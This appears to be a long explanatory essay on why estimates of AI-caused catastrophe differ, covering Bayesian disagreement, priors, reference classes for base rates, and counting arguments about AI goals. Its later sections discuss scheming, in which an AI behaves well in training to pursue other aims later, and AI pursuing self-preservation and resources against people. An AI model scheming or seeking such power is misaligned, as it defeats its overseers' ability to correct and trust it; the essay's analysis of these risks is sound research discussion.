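Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that more data need not remove such differences, even small ones. One of their examples is an inspector looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspector finds it everywhere in the country, the likelier explanation is that the instruments are wrong. The inspector is learning about the programme and the reliability of the evidence at the same time.

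In the simplest version of their model, the world is in one of two states, A or B, and two people watch an endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. In state A most signals are *a*, and in state B most are *b*. If both people know the exact proportions, say 75% *a* in state A and 25% in state B, they eventually learn the state from the long-run share of *a* signals and agree, whatever their priors.

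Acemoglu and colleagues then make each person slightly unsure of the proportions. A person has a favoured value for the share of "correct" signals (*a* in state A, *b* in state B) and puts probability 1 − ε on the true share lying in a band of width λ around it. The remaining ε is spread evenly over all shares from 0 to 100%. After endless data the person knows the actual share of *a* signals. If it falls in the band for state A, the Bayes factor for A over B is

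(1 − ε(1 − λ)) / (ελ)

If the share falls in the band for state B, the factor is the inverse. If it falls in neither band, the factor is 1, because that share was equally improbable in both states. The person then concludes that the signals were uninformative and keeps their prior.

Suppose ε and λ are both 0.01, the first person favours 75% and the second favours 77%. Their bands, 74.5% to 75.5% and 76.5% to 77.5%, don't overlap. If the share of *a* signals turns out to be 75%, the first person's Bayes factor for A is about 9,900 and the second person's is 1. If both started with 50% credence in A, then after an infinite amount of shared data the first is at 99.99% and the second is still at 50%.

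Both could have predicted this. Each was 99% sure beforehand that the share would fall in one of their own bands, so each expected to be the only one to learn the truth.

This can happen near any model in which people know the proportions. However small the uncertainty about the proportions, some forms of it leave both people almost certain that they will always disagree substantially. If their priors on A and B also differ, a substantial gap remains whatever the long-run share turns out to be. The result is compatible with the merging theorem because the two people do come to agree about future signals, even though they still disagree about the state behind them.

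Only some small doubts have this effect. Two people with the same prior and identical beliefs about the signals will always agree. In one standard version of the model, agreement also persists if the probability of large deviations from the favoured value falls very fast, as in a normal distribution, but fails if it falls slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, when the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate. In an illustration with ε and λ at 0.001, expected disagreement shrank at first and began to grow rapidly only after about 30 observations.

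For AI, the idea behind the model matters more than the limit of infinite data, because nobody has an endless series of comparable signals about superhuman AI, and doubts about how to read the existing ones are considerable. Paul and Nora moved further apart after a single test result, and the theorem gives a reason not to assume that a longer run of similar tests would bring them back together.

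### Two senses of "prior"

The two camps seem to contradict each other, but part of the conflict comes from the word "prior". A complete Bayesian model begins with a joint prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of hypothesis and evidence. Likelihoods follow from it:

P(evidence | catastrophe) = P(evidence and catastrophe) / P(catastrophe)

Paul's and Nora's beliefs about concealment are therefore part of their joint priors, along with their 10% and 60%. Under Bayes' rule, the same joint prior and the same evidence always lead to the same posterior, so if two perfect Bayesians share all their evidence and still disagree, their joint priors must differ. In this wide sense, "priors explain the disagreement" is true by definition, and no study could refute it.

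In the narrow sense, a prior is only the starting credence in catastrophe, so the claim that priors explain the gap is empirical and could be false. For Paul and Nora, priors in the wide sense account for all 5.9 bits of the final gap, while priors in the narrow sense account for 3.8. In the version where both began at 20%, narrow priors account for none of the gap.

The essay on non-canonical probabilities uses the wide sense, since its frameworks also determine which way news should move the estimate. The commenter who invented starting figures for Yudkowsky and Bentham's Bulldog uses the narrow sense, since both men in that example give the evidence roughly the same weight.

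The "priors game" exchange moved from the narrow sense of "prior" to the wide one. The first commenter began with rough base rates for how new technology turns out, which is close to the narrow sense. After the second commenter objected, the first said "differences in underlying worldviews" was a better description and gave the example of believing that most institutions are incompetent. That belief affects how a person interprets almost any news about AI, so it belongs to the wide sense. The second commenter argued that two well-informed people would have converged, but this works only against narrow priors, because it depends on both people interpreting their information the same way.

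The critic who used the meteor example made the boldest claim, that an ideal reasoner could eliminate the influence of every prior relevant to AI doom, wide or narrow. Xu's examples show only that evidence can overwhelm a tiny starting credence when everyone agrees how to read it, as they do when a stranger gives his name. Such agreement is often missing in disputes about AI.

It isn't always obvious whether a belief is a prior or a reading of the evidence. In the debate about Yudkowsky, another commenter imagined a person who has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, and who therefore estimates their own chance of being murdered at 50%. The person's mistake is to conclude too much from a single death, though they might call the 50% a prior. A friend could correct it by asking how often people who lose someone to murder are later murdered themselves.

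## The case against giving a single probability

Some people accept that priors dominate estimates of AI catastrophe and conclude that a single figure misleads. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such figures. They argue that hardly any evidence can change people's minds about AI extinction, and they suspect that forecasts depend heavily on the priors people held before they began forecasting. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that it doesn't meet this obligation by citing a number without a justification.

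### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a doubter in three ways: with past frequencies, with a causal model, or with personal judgement backed by a track record.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Defining "similar" differently might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

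A good causal model can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroid strikes. Researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable physics exists for AI risk, which depends on technical progress and on how governments behave. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it must match the brain, but such estimates don't show how likely people are to lose control of it. Growiec and Prettner's formula has the form of a causal model, but someone still has to guess its four inputs.

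The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would be convinced, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of forecasts of AI extinction.

They add that it is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster overstates small risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below ε = 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, G does worse than F by an average of order ε² per question. Scores vary by chance far more than that, so F would need on the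 order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to reliably outscore G. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion.

These figures overstate the problem because F and G answer different questions in the thought experiment. If they answered the same ones, chance would affect their scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. A test made up of rare events would need even fewer. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and F gives each a probability of one in a million. If none happens, the Bayes factor in F's favour is about 20. Such a test can therefore detect overstated risks, but F's success with other rare events might not carry over to AI.

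Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published estimates to be too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce them. They acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That principle about government gives no reason to think the true probability is low.

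Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds the objection that p(doom) is unfalsifiable. If someone says 30%, neither survival nor catastrophe would prove them wrong. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of such forecasts, and anyone can check whether it rained about 30% of the time. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether AI models that pass safety tests behave differently once in use.

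### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability combines the strength of the evidence for an outcome with the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn proposes separating the two. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the outcome. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Ignorance is the difference between plausibility and belief.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four can have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The true chance must lie between these bounds, and the gap between them comes entirely from the three unseen faces. If you had to give one number, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

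The same arithmetic shows how much a p(doom) can leave out. The last two rows of the table use estimates from a Forecasting Research Institute study, in which the "skeptics" put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and the "concerned" put it at 25%. Lohn made up the strengths of evidence to show what could produce such estimates.

| Case | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Single probability |
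| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 33% |
| Catastrophe, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Catastrophe, nearly total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |
| Skeptics, one possibility | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned, one possibility | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

Two people who both say 25% could mean very different things. The skeptics and the concerned could also agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on how much evidence there is against it.

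Lohn calculates the single probability by dividing the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it. This assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. Someone who expected half of the die's hidden faces to have stars would say 42%, not 33%. The assumption matters much more for catastrophe, where almost everything is unknown. Assuming a 50% chance of catastrophe in the unknown part gives an estimate of 50%, while assuming a 1% chance gives 1.1%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior for the unknown part.

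Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may stop being bounds on a probability when one combines experts who conflict. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If both instead assign the rest to safety, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict on the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is doubtful for people who have read the same papers.

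Lohn calls this variety of answers an important shortcoming. But the practical proposal is only to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, in addition to asking for a probability.

### Sets of priors

Another approach keeps Bayes' rule but doesn't require choosing one prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's state of belief to a committee. Each member has a precise prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

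Take a committee with every prior from 0.1% to 25%, so that Carl and Anna are its most extreme members. Everyone agrees on a piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of 5:

- The lowest odds go from 1/999 to 5/999, a probability of about 0.5%.
- The highest odds go from 1/3 to 5/3, a probability of 62.5%.

The evidence has made every member of the committee more worried, but the range of their probabilities has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62. The highest odds are still 333 times the lowest, because an agreed Bayes factor multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

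Disagreement about the evidence widens the range. If some members thought the evidence irrelevant and kept their priors, the range would run from 0.1% to 62.5%. Evidence can also create a range where there was none. A committee of the two people in Nielsen and Stewart's coin example would go from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%.

Someone who wants to assume nothing might allow every prior from 0 to 1. The same evidence then moves a prior of 0.2% to 1%, one of 16.7% to 50%, and one of 95.2% to 99%. Every posterior can be reached from some prior, so the range is still 0 to 1, and it would be even with a Bayes factor of a million.

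*Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (Vallinder 2018) describes a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. This looks like excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair, but a person who began with every possible prior still can't say how likely heads is on the next flip. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley was untroubled by such results because he thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that should have trivial consequences. He also thought that priors which assume only a little can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

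But leaving out the extreme starting estimates isn't always enough. Vallinder proves that if the committee starts with estimates for heads between, say, 10% and 90%, its later range can still include everything in between, because some members may be extremely stubborn. A member who starts at 90%, with as much confidence as a million earlier flips would justify, drops only to 89.96% after the 1,000 flips. Excluding such members requires a judgement about how quickly people ought to learn. Vallinder concludes that choosing the starting set is largely subjective, so this approach loses much of its advantage over choosing a single prior.

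### In defence of stated numbers

Ranges for AI risk have the same weakness, because people who disagree about a number will also disagree about the endpoints. LeCun would say 0.1% is too high for the bottom, and Yudkowsky would say 25% is far too low for the top. A range that included both their views, from 0.01% to 95%, would become 0.05% to 99% after the same evidence.

Decisions also require weighing costs against benefits. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, it is worth adopting if it costs less than a tenth of the original probability times the loss from a catastrophe. That limit is 0.05% of the loss if the probability is 0.5%, and 6.25% if it is 62.5%. Across the whole range, then, a measure is worth adopting if it costs less than 0.05% of the loss and not worth adopting if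 it costs more than 6.25%. Between those limits, the decision depends on which probability is used. A government that rejects a measure costing 1% of the loss is acting as if the probability were below 10%, even if it has never stated a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the other inputs. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that it is uncertain even whether a policy would help or harm, and that nobody knows how to put a value on a loss of liberty. A p(doom) also doesn't supply the "tenth" in the example. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that the figure isn't conditional on what people do about the risk, though it might be much lower with effective global regulation than with none. A policymaker needs the probability in each case, so this is a reason to ask for more probabilities.

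People who refuse to give a probability may still rely on one. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a cut-off near 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable.

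The blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for one-off events, including the destruction of humanity by AI, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him on the principle, but they object that estimates of AI catastrophe lack the justification that policy requires.

Even a poorly justified number can help people find out where they disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who build advanced AI for their p(doom). Someone below 1% probably needs to hear the basic arguments, while someone at 80% already accepts them and can talk about what to do. According to the post, the number is much less useful between people who know the subject well. Yudkowsky, despite his very high estimate, also dislikes p(doom) and would rather discuss the factual questions behind it, according to *Yudkowsky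 on "Don't use p(doom)"*. One commenter on that post replied that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have models that yield at least a rough probability that it will happen.

### Which policies suit both ends of the range

The Cosmos Institute essay points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap steps that are easy to reverse, and set thresholds for doing more. Someone still has to decide the size of the budget, but a cheap first step can be worthwhile whether the probability is 0.5% or 62.5%.

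*AI as Normal Technology* lists policies Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. People with a very different outlook support much of this list. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write with three forecasters who think AI will probably transform the world within about a decade. Both sides want independent audits, transparency from developers and stronger whistleblower protection, and neither would let current AI systems control critical infrastructure on their own.

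People who agree on these measures may still disagree about how much is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader who questioned their confidence asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A whistleblower law may meet both conditions, but someone who puts the risk at 62.5% would hardly think it sufficient.

Other policies help in one future and do harm in another. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it would also concentrate power and leave many systems exposed to the same flaw. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and risks. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that compromise is unlikely to work, and they favour openness for now, with a readiness to change course. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment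 Institute, 2026), they add that restrictions would gain only a few months, because open models are only that far behind the best closed ones. They also argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than other policies. Openness for now is a sensible default for someone whose estimate is near the bottom of the range, but someone near the top would worry that changing course may come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

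## Which past cases AI should be compared with

An estimate of AI risk based on past frequencies depends on which past cases count as similar to AI. Advanced AI looks unlikely to wipe anyone out when compared with earlier inventions, but very dangerous when compared with the spread of humans across the world, which many large animals did not survive. This choice is one of three starting assumptions that separate high estimates from low ones, along with how hard it is to build safe AI and how much an abstract argument should change a forecast.

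### The reference class problem

Suppose Maria is 60, smokes and runs marathons, and we want to estimate her chance of reaching 85. We could start with smokers her age, of whom, say, 40% reach 85, or with marathon runners her age, of whom 80% do. Forecasters call a group of past cases used this way a reference class, and the share in which the event happened its base rate. The rules of probability don't determine which base rate to use. The two figures also don't determine the rate for people who both smoke and run marathons, which could be almost anything if few people do both. A narrower class contains people more like Maria but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only her.

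Many philosophers think the reference class problem affects only frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an event within a class. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects versions of the other main accounts of probability, including the one behind p(doom), which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. An account that allows any internally consistent set of degrees of belief avoids the problem, but Hájek thinks such an account leaves it unclear why probabilities should guide what people do.

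### New technologies, false alarms and industrial revolutions

LeCun compares AI with earlier technologies. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that one of LeCun's premises was that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the base rate of extinction from earlier technologies is zero.

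The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another guest, also compared AI with technology but chose complex software. No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs, so the base rate of failure is 100%. The two records are compatible, because people have so far survived the bugs and fixed many of them. Yampolskiy objects that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Earlier inventions also did not make plans of their own, and people worry that advanced AI will.

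A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study of AI disagreements gave a longer list of things that had never happened. For example, nobody had built AI with general human-level ability, and no technology that had killed over a million people was cheap and easy to copy. The reader thought these precedents put the burden of proof on people who expect a catastrophe. But some of them show only that dangerous technology is hard to build, and are little help in predicting what would happen if somebody built it.

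Another class is false alarms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on that study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists the classes that participants mentioned, and the skeptics and the concerned favoured different ones. One was earlier fears about technology, such as the Y2K bug, which people expected to crash computers on 1 January 2000. Every prediction of human extinction whose deadline has passed was wrong, so this base rate is also zero. We could hardly have observed any other rate, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some of those came true. Y2K itself may not have been a false alarm, because programmers spent years repairing software before the date.

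The same list includes the Industrial Revolution and the economic growth that followed other new technologies. These cases suggest that AI would bring large changes over decades and leave people in charge. But there are very few such cases, and the machines of the Industrial Revolution needed people to run them, whereas high estimates of p(doom) usually concern AI that would not. Horses, whose numbers collapsed once engines could do their work, might be a better guide than factory workers.

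### What happened to large animals

The concerned participants started from a different precedent, the arrival of a more intelligent species. The data are better for this class than for any of the others. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that 46 of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more (81%) died out in prehistory.

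The figure is much lower when the class includes mammals of all sizes. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, compared with about 5,700 alive today. The regional figures below come from *Regional patterns of postglacial changes in the Palearctic mammalian diversity*.

| Class | Share lost |
| --- | --- |
| All mammals | 6% |
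| Large animals, Africa | 25% |
| Large animals, Europe, North Africa and northern Asia | 37% |
| Large animals, North America | 69% |
| Large animals, South America (genera) | 80% |
| Plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more | 81% |

The odds in the last row are about 68 times those in the first, so people who agree that species are the right comparison can still differ by about 6 bits. A skeptic in the study used cockroaches as the comparison instead, and pointed out that nobody has tried to eradicate them from the whole Earth.

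Humans may not have caused all these losses, and some researchers blame changes in climate in a debate that has lasted two centuries. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) mapped 177 extinct species of large mammal across 229 regions and found that the history of human settlement explained the pattern much better than climate did. Losses were worst where modern humans were the first humans of any kind to arrive, as in South America, and mildest in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors. By analogy, the danger from AI might depend on whether people have time to adapt to it. Someone who expects gradual progress could see Africa as the closer match, while someone who expects a sudden jump could choose South America.

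The extinctions were also slow. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. At a steady rate, losing 81% of species in 13,500 years means losing only 0.9% in the 74 years from now to 2100. But AI systems may act much faster than Stone Age hunters, so calendar years may be the wrong measure.

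The comparison is weaker for two other reasons. People choose how to train AI, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like. The 57 species are also far from 57 independent tests, because they all encountered humans. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used genetic data to reconstruct the population histories of 139 surviving large species and found that 91% had declined. Total numbers of large animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. If doom includes disempowerment or population collapse, the base rate from this class is therefore higher than the extinction rate alone.

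### Estimating a rate from zero events

A base rate of 0% could never rise, whatever the evidence, so statisticians put a prior on the unknown rate and update that instead. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every rate p from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The probability of n cases without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ for each p, and the average rate after seeing them is:

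∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

If s of the n cases were catastrophes, the same method gives Laplace's rule of succession:

**(s + 1)/(n + 2)**

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/12 (8.3%) chance that the next technology causes a catastrophe after 10 harmless ones, and a 1/1,002 (0.1%) chance after 1,000. Someone could get from the first figure to the second without learning anything, by dividing the same technologies more finely, for example by counting electric motors, lamps and telephones separately instead of as "electricity".

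In the 20th century Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. He wanted a method that gives equivalent answers whether it is applied to probabilities, odds or another scale. If s of n past technologies caused a catastrophe, his prior leads to an estimate of (s + 0.5)/(n + 1) for the next one. That is 4.5% after 10 harmless technologies and 0.05% after 1,000.

One can also count years. Under Laplace's prior, after n years without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). The table dates AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and our species from about 300,000 years ago.

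| Record without a catastrophe | Question | Laplace | Jeffreys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 technologies | The next technology | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 technologies | The next technology | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 70 years of AI research | By 2100 | 51% | 30% |
| 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | By 2100 | 0.025% | 0.012% |

Switching formulas moves each estimate by about 1 bit. Changing the reference class from years of AI research to years of human existence moves it by 12 bits, slightly more than the distance between the Summit median and 0.01%.

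The formulas have the most influence when there is little data. If the class is the farming and industrial revolutions, Laplace's rule gives 25% and Jeffreys's gives 17%. With no cases at all, both give 50%. These figures mostly reflect the prior. The two rules nearly agree for the 46 lost species out of 57, giving 79.7% and 80.2%.

Both rules also assume that the next case has the same unknown chance of catastrophe as the earlier ones. A thousand harmless kitchen gadgets would then count as evidence about AI. Seventy years of AI research would count as seventy chances for a catastrophe, although for most of that time no program could have come close to causing one. Whoever chooses a class is judging that AI resembles its members in the ways that matter, and the formulas provide no way to test that judgment.

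### Counting the goals an AI might have

Laplace treated all rates as equally likely because he had no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Some writers apply it to the goals of a superintelligent AI. Nobody knows what such an AI would want, so they ask what share of all possible goals would be bad for people.

Skeptics in the study argued that getting rid of humans would help achieve only a small share of possible goals. Concerned participants argued that it would help achieve most of them, because humans compete for resources and might interfere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues similarly that nearly any goal leads to subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which could bring an AI into conflict with people even if its main goal had nothing to do with them.

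Suppose there are a million possible goals, of which one is human welfare, one is human extinction, and the other 999,998 don't mention people. Both sides could accept this list. They would disagree about what an AI with one of the 999,998 goals would do to people in its way, which is a question about cause and effect. The results also depend on how finely one divides the goals:

| Number of equally likely options | Bad only if the AI aims at extinction | Bad unless the AI aims at human welfare |
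| --- | --- | --- |
| Two: it has that aim or it doesn't | 50% | 50% |
| Three: welfare, extinction, anything else | 33% | 67% |
| A million separate goals | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

Careless grouping is only part of the problem, as a geometry puzzle called Bertrand's paradox shows. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies the paradox to the debate. The puzzle involves a circle and a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on the circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

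- Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle gives 1/3.
- Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle gives 1/2.
- Choosing the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle gives 1/4.

Each method of drawing the chord treats all its options equally, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies which method to use. For AI, training selects the goal, so a count of possible goals means little without some account of what training favours.

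A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing the possibilities, unless someone deliberately built friendliness in. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it is to make training similarly favour AI that spares people.

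The commenter had already conceded much of this. As an illustration, they put the chance that a randomly assembled superintelligence would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. They then raised it to about 20% for one built on a model already trained on large amounts of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. On those figures, the estimate depends far more on beliefs about training than on the original count.

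There is some reason to expect training to favour human values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that language models get most of their values from the people whose writing they learn from, and that this writing contains many different goals. A random draw from all conceivable goals is therefore a poor guide to the goals these models learn. But absorbing human values doesn't make a system safe, since people seek power too.

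Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a random goal more precisely. He takes a fixed list of outcomes and lets an agent value them in any way, with no outcome more likely than another to be highly valued. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful to most such agents. But it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result predicts less than it seems to. It predicts more for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power. The probabilities can still depend on how the list divides up the outcomes.

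### Belrose and Pope against counting

The best-known dispute over counting is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith argued that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could do equally well with almost any long-term goal. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

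Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that Carlsmith's reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. Of all the functions that answer those 992 correctly, the share that gets even half of the rest right is too small for standard software to calculate. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

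Networks can also fit their training examples in ways that fail on new ones, so a lack of bad solutions can't explain this success. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The internal settings of these networks were often similar to those of the good networks, yet ordinary training still produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't select at random from everything that fits the data, and that people should put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

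Defenders of counting answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted a network's internal settings instead of the functions it could learn. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add. The defenders think misaligned goals would still far outnumber good ones under any reasonable weighting of this kind.

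One commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is near 60%. The commenter also described an AI that learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far right. The AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would have fitted the same games.

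A defender of the counting argument replied that such examples stop helping once an AI is capable enough to scheme, because a capable schemer's best strategy during training is to give the right answers whatever its goal, so the training data fit every goal equally well. But the defender agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

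The addition example shows that counting everything that fits the data is a poor guide to what training produces. A figure as low as 0.1% also needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, which the example doesn't provide. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing an opportunity. Researchers can investigate this claim about training without counting goals.

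### Averaging and testing the classes

Someone unsure which class is right could average the estimates from several. Two such estimates are the 0.1% from 1,000 harmless technologies and the 81% from the largest plant-eaters, ignoring how long the animals took to die out. Averaging these two estimates with equal weights gives 40%, and giving the animals only 1% of the weight still gives 0.9%. These averages are about 6 bits apart, compared with 12 bits for the original estimates.

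Averaging also makes the most extreme estimates harder to defend. Someone whose estimate is below 0.01% would have to give the animals less than about 1/8,000 of the weight, even if every other class implied no risk. Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% must rest on more than base rates, because no average of these two classes can exceed 81%.

However, people who disagree about the classes will probably disagree about the weights. They also have to choose how to average. With equal weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 6%, whereas averaging the probabilities gave 40%.

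One way to choose a reference class is to test how well each candidate predicts past cases. Insurers, for example, can check which way of grouping drivers best predicts accidents. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Even where past data exist, extrapolating a base rate isn't always the best method. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than experts' forecasts over two years or less.

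Past cases can't show which of the main comparisons, with other technologies or with a more intelligent species, is the better guide to the risk of extinction. Both would have led people to predict correctly that electricity and aircraft wouldn't end humanity, the second because neither invention was more intelligent than its makers. Some narrower claims are easier to test. Historians could check how long countermeasures took to follow earlier breakthroughs, and how much damage came first. If countermeasures usually arrived quickly, LeCun's comparison would look stronger, although Yampolskiy could still object that all those societies survived their first mistakes.

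## Whether building safe advanced AI succeeds or fails by default

Engineers made aircraft and steam boilers safer by studying early crashes and explosions. Many people with low estimates of p(doom) expect AI to become safer in the same way. Many people with high estimates think that AI will at some point have to work on the first attempt, which new and poorly understood technology rarely does. The first group expects advanced AI to be safe by default, unless something unusual goes wrong, while the second expects a catastrophe unless people do something unusually difficult.

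### The case for default failure

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

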